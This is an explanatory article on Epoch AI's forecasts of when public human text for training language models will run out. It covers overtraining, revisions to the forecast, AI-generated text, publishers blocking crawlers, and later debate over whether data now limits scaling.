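| Overtrained 5× | 100 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2027 |
| Overtrained 100× | 2,000 | 10 | 2.6 | 2025 |

Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about elevenfold and the 8-billion-parameter version close to a hundredfold. Developers tend to overtrain their largest models less because doing so is so expensive.

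Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer that divides a fixed computing budget between training a model and serving it to customers. Demand rises with the model's quality and falls with its price. If a 1% price cut raises demand by 1.1%, the most profitable policy is close to compute-optimal. If it raises demand by 2%, the developer should overtrain about fivefold. If demand responds still more strongly to both price and quality, the most profitable amount of overtraining reaches a hundredfold at GPT-4's scale. The researchers assumed these values rather than measuring them, so the model shows that the date when human text runs out depends on the market for AI services, but it can't determine that date.

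After running out of new text, a developer could keep enlarging the model while training it on the same text, which Epoch AI calls undertraining. With the stock fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this could deliver gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in computing power under normal scaling, but would require a hundred to a thousand times more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that undertraining could sustain progress, at a slowing pace, for another three to six years.

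### Why Epoch AI withdrew the 2024 date

The 2022 version modelled high-quality text on the best-known corpora of the time, which were about half web text and half books, papers, news and code. The limited supply of books and papers capped the size of the whole mixture. The estimate came to 9 trillion words, or about 11 trillion tokens. Epoch (now Epoch AI) gave a median date for running out of mid-2024 if past dataset growth continued and early 2024 if datasets grew with computing power.

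Two findings from 2023 overturned that estimate. Carefully filtered web text trained models better than curated collections did, which raised the estimate of high-quality text about fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times without much harm, which raised the effective stock by another two to five times. The estimated stock grew from about 10 trillion tokens to 300 trillion. With the amount of text used for training growing 2.4 times a year, a stock thirty times larger lasts 3.9 years longer, which moved the forecast from 2024 to 2028.

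The forecast was roughly right about demand but underestimated supply. DBRX, a Databricks model, reportedly trained on 12 trillion tokens in early 2024, and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Datasets therefore passed the supposed limit of 11 trillion tokens roughly on schedule, and developers kept going.

The old date circulated for a while after the evidence had changed. In April 2024, Stanford University's AI Index repeated it, and news outlets warned that the largest models could run out of new text that year. Quach (2024) reported in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* that the leader of the study did not expect AI companies to feel the shortage until at least the end of the decade.

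### What AI-generated text does to the date

Epoch AI's forecast concerns human text, and the 2024 paper treats AI-generated text as a possible extra supply. It cites a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year, which is close to the paper's estimate of all the high-quality words in Common Crawl. The researchers considered such text promising in fields where software can check the answers, such as mathematics and programming, and uncertain elsewhere.

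The paper does not subtract AI text from the stock, although Google's index counts a page whoever wrote it. The effect of subtracting it is easy to calculate. If a fraction a of the stock is unusable and datasets grow by a factor g each year, exhaustion comes earlier by

years earlier = ln[1 ÷ (1 − a)] ÷ ln(g)

| Fraction of the stock lost | Corresponding AI share | Months earlier at 2.4× growth |
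|---|---|---|
| 5% | all English crawls to August 2026, pooled | 0.7 |
| 10% | English pages in early 2024 | 1.4 |
| 24% | all pages in the August 2026 crawl | 3.8 |
| 50% | new articles in 2026 | 9.5 |
| 80% | the highest projection for all pages in 2030 | 22 |

At the growth rate of 2.7 times a year in Epoch AI's 2025 report, the 24% row becomes 3.3 months and the 50% row becomes 8.4 months. The range in the estimated stock, from 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens, corresponds to 2.6 years, so even losing half of the stock would move the date by less than a third of that time.

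The lower rows also overstate the effect. AI pages mostly join the web alongside human ones, and older crawls still contain the human pages, so a 24% AI share in a crawl does not mean that 24% of human text has disappeared. Epoch AI's estimate needs to be reduced only by the AI share of the pages it counted in about 2024, which was probably no more than 10%. Filtering with a detector that wrongly removes 4.5% of human pages would also bring the date forward, but by less than three weeks.

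Chatbots could also reduce the supply of human text by leading people to write less for the web. The 2022 version estimated that the stock of web text was growing by about 7% a year. If that growth stopped, datasets starting from 15 trillion tokens would catch up with a stock of 300 trillion about three and a half months sooner. A slowdown in human writing therefore hardly affects this forecast, because the web already holds far more text than people add in a year.

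Deliberately generated text has the opposite effect. A developer that generates a third of its corpus needs a third less human text for the same total, which delays exhaustion by about 5.6 months. This more than offsets the loss of 24% of the stock to contamination, provided that the generated text is as useful as the text it replaces.

Language matters more than either. If Common Crawl's mix of languages is typical, a developer that trains only on English can use about 45% of the text and would run out about 11 months earlier than one that uses every language.

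### Publishers that block crawlers

Some human text is still online but closed to AI developers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply common training corpora, checking their terms of service and their robots.txt files, in which site owners tell crawlers which pages to leave alone. Within a year, owners had fully restricted about 5% of the tokens in C4, a corpus that Google built from Common Crawl, and 28% of the tokens from its most actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of the corpus.

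By the formula above, losing 5% of the stock would bring exhaustion forward by less than a month, losing 28% by four and a half months, and losing 45% by about eight months. These are upper limits for text that crawlers had already collected, because a new robots.txt file does not remove pages from old archives. Crawlers can also ignore the file.

Blocking crawlers could affect the AI share more than the date when human text runs out. Many of the publishers that restrict access pay people to write, while content farms have little reason to block crawlers. In a crawl with 240 AI pages and 760 human ones, losing 5% of the human pages would raise the AI share from 24% to 25%, and losing 28% would raise it to 30%.

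Epoch AI does not expect copyright to reduce the volume of text much, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer used their work, and large publishers can sell access, as Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media have done with OpenAI. It expects restrictions to affect books and reputable news most, which are a small share of the tokens but among the highest in quality.

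### What has happened since 2024

Epoch AI's later estimates have moved in both directions.

| Forecast | Stock, trillion tokens | Date for public human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 10, high-quality only | 2024 |
| June 2024 | 300 (100 to 1,000) | 2028 (2026 to 2032) |
| Follow-up analysis | 500, unadjusted | in about five years |
| 2025 | 100 to 1,000 | plausibly before 2027 |

The follow-up skipped the quality and repetition adjustments. The indexed web holds about 30 times as much text as the largest known dataset, so a compute-optimal developer could use 30 times the data and 30 times the parameters, which requires 900 times the computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, reaching that level takes 4.9 years. The 2025 report gives a faster rate of dataset growth and stresses that overtraining uses up the text sooner.

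Datasets of publicly known size have grown more slowly than the trend. Datasets growing 2.4 times a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would have reached 86 trillion by April 2026. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano trained on only 25 trillion, counting repeats, which is about 8% of the effective stock. But the companies that publish their dataset sizes have far less computing power than the leading ones, which keep theirs secret, so the published figures are not enough to tell whether the forecast is on track.

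Some of the growth in computing power has gone to training stages after pretraining. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. For 18 months, its gains came from later training stages, mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks successfully. Reinforcement learning needs little human text. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers, and that the model generated trillions of tokens while working on them.

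The shift is weak evidence of a data shortage, because developers had other reasons for it. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI had problems with pretraining that it has since fixed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes the AI researcher Bob McGrew, who says that "pre-training isn't dead" and attributes the pause to the better returns that reasoning offered for a time. The same article reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, without a marked gain. The additional text may have been of little use, or xAI's training recipe may have been poor.

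### Whether data limits scaling now

Elon Musk said in early 2025 that AI developers had exhausted all human data, and OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both claims. OpenMined builds software for working with private data, so it has an interest in arguing that much data remains unused, but estimates of the amount of private text support the argument. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed platforms and messaging apps each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens, and that adding this text would delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They doubt that developers will use much of it, because doing so would violate users' privacy and because competing companies control it.

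Researchers who study pretraining increasingly treat text as the scarce input. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) argues that fresh text is now limited and that developers must spend extra computing power repeating, paraphrasing or distilling what they have. 姚's article *大模型竞争进入下半场* (2026), in China's Science and Technology Daily, cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that limited high-quality text may constrain progress.

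Patel and Han (2026) tried to measure how much text quality matters in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on each combination of model design and public corpus from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, millions of times less than a leading model, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less. They argue that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic text cannot extend the supply, though they see no particular reason to expect this.

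They also say that developers overtrain leading models by up to a hundredfold. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year and reach 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, they use about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. A compute-optimal model at that scale needs about 37 trillion tokens, one overtrained tenfold needs 115 trillion, and one overtrained a hundredfold needs 365 trillion, which is roughly the entire effective stock. The leading developers may therefore have reached Epoch AI's limit already or may have used only a tenth of the stock, depending on how much they overtrain, which they do not publish.

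A shortage of data does not yet seem to be limiting scaling as a whole. Epoch AI expects developers to have enough data until 2030 if either synthetic text or images and video prove useful. Measured in tokens, images, video and audio could enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more, though nobody knows how much training on them improves a model's command of language. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the forecast, was more pessimistic when he told Fortune (2024) that if you are short of data, you "can't really scale up your models efficiently anymore".

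Leading laboratories have spent far more on computing power than on data, and Epoch AI expected that a reversal would be a sign of a real data bottleneck. Investors are already paying more for data. 姚 reports that Snorkel AI, which sells training datasets, is now worth over $3.5 billion, three times as much as a year earlier. That is still small compared with the billions of dollars of hardware used for each leading model.

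The shortage is clearest outside English. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028. By Epoch AI's estimate of the indexed web, that share is about 6.6 trillion raw tokens, or 5 trillion after its adjustments. The adjusted figure is a third of what Llama 3 trained on in 2024, so a developer relying only on public Chinese text would have run out years ago.
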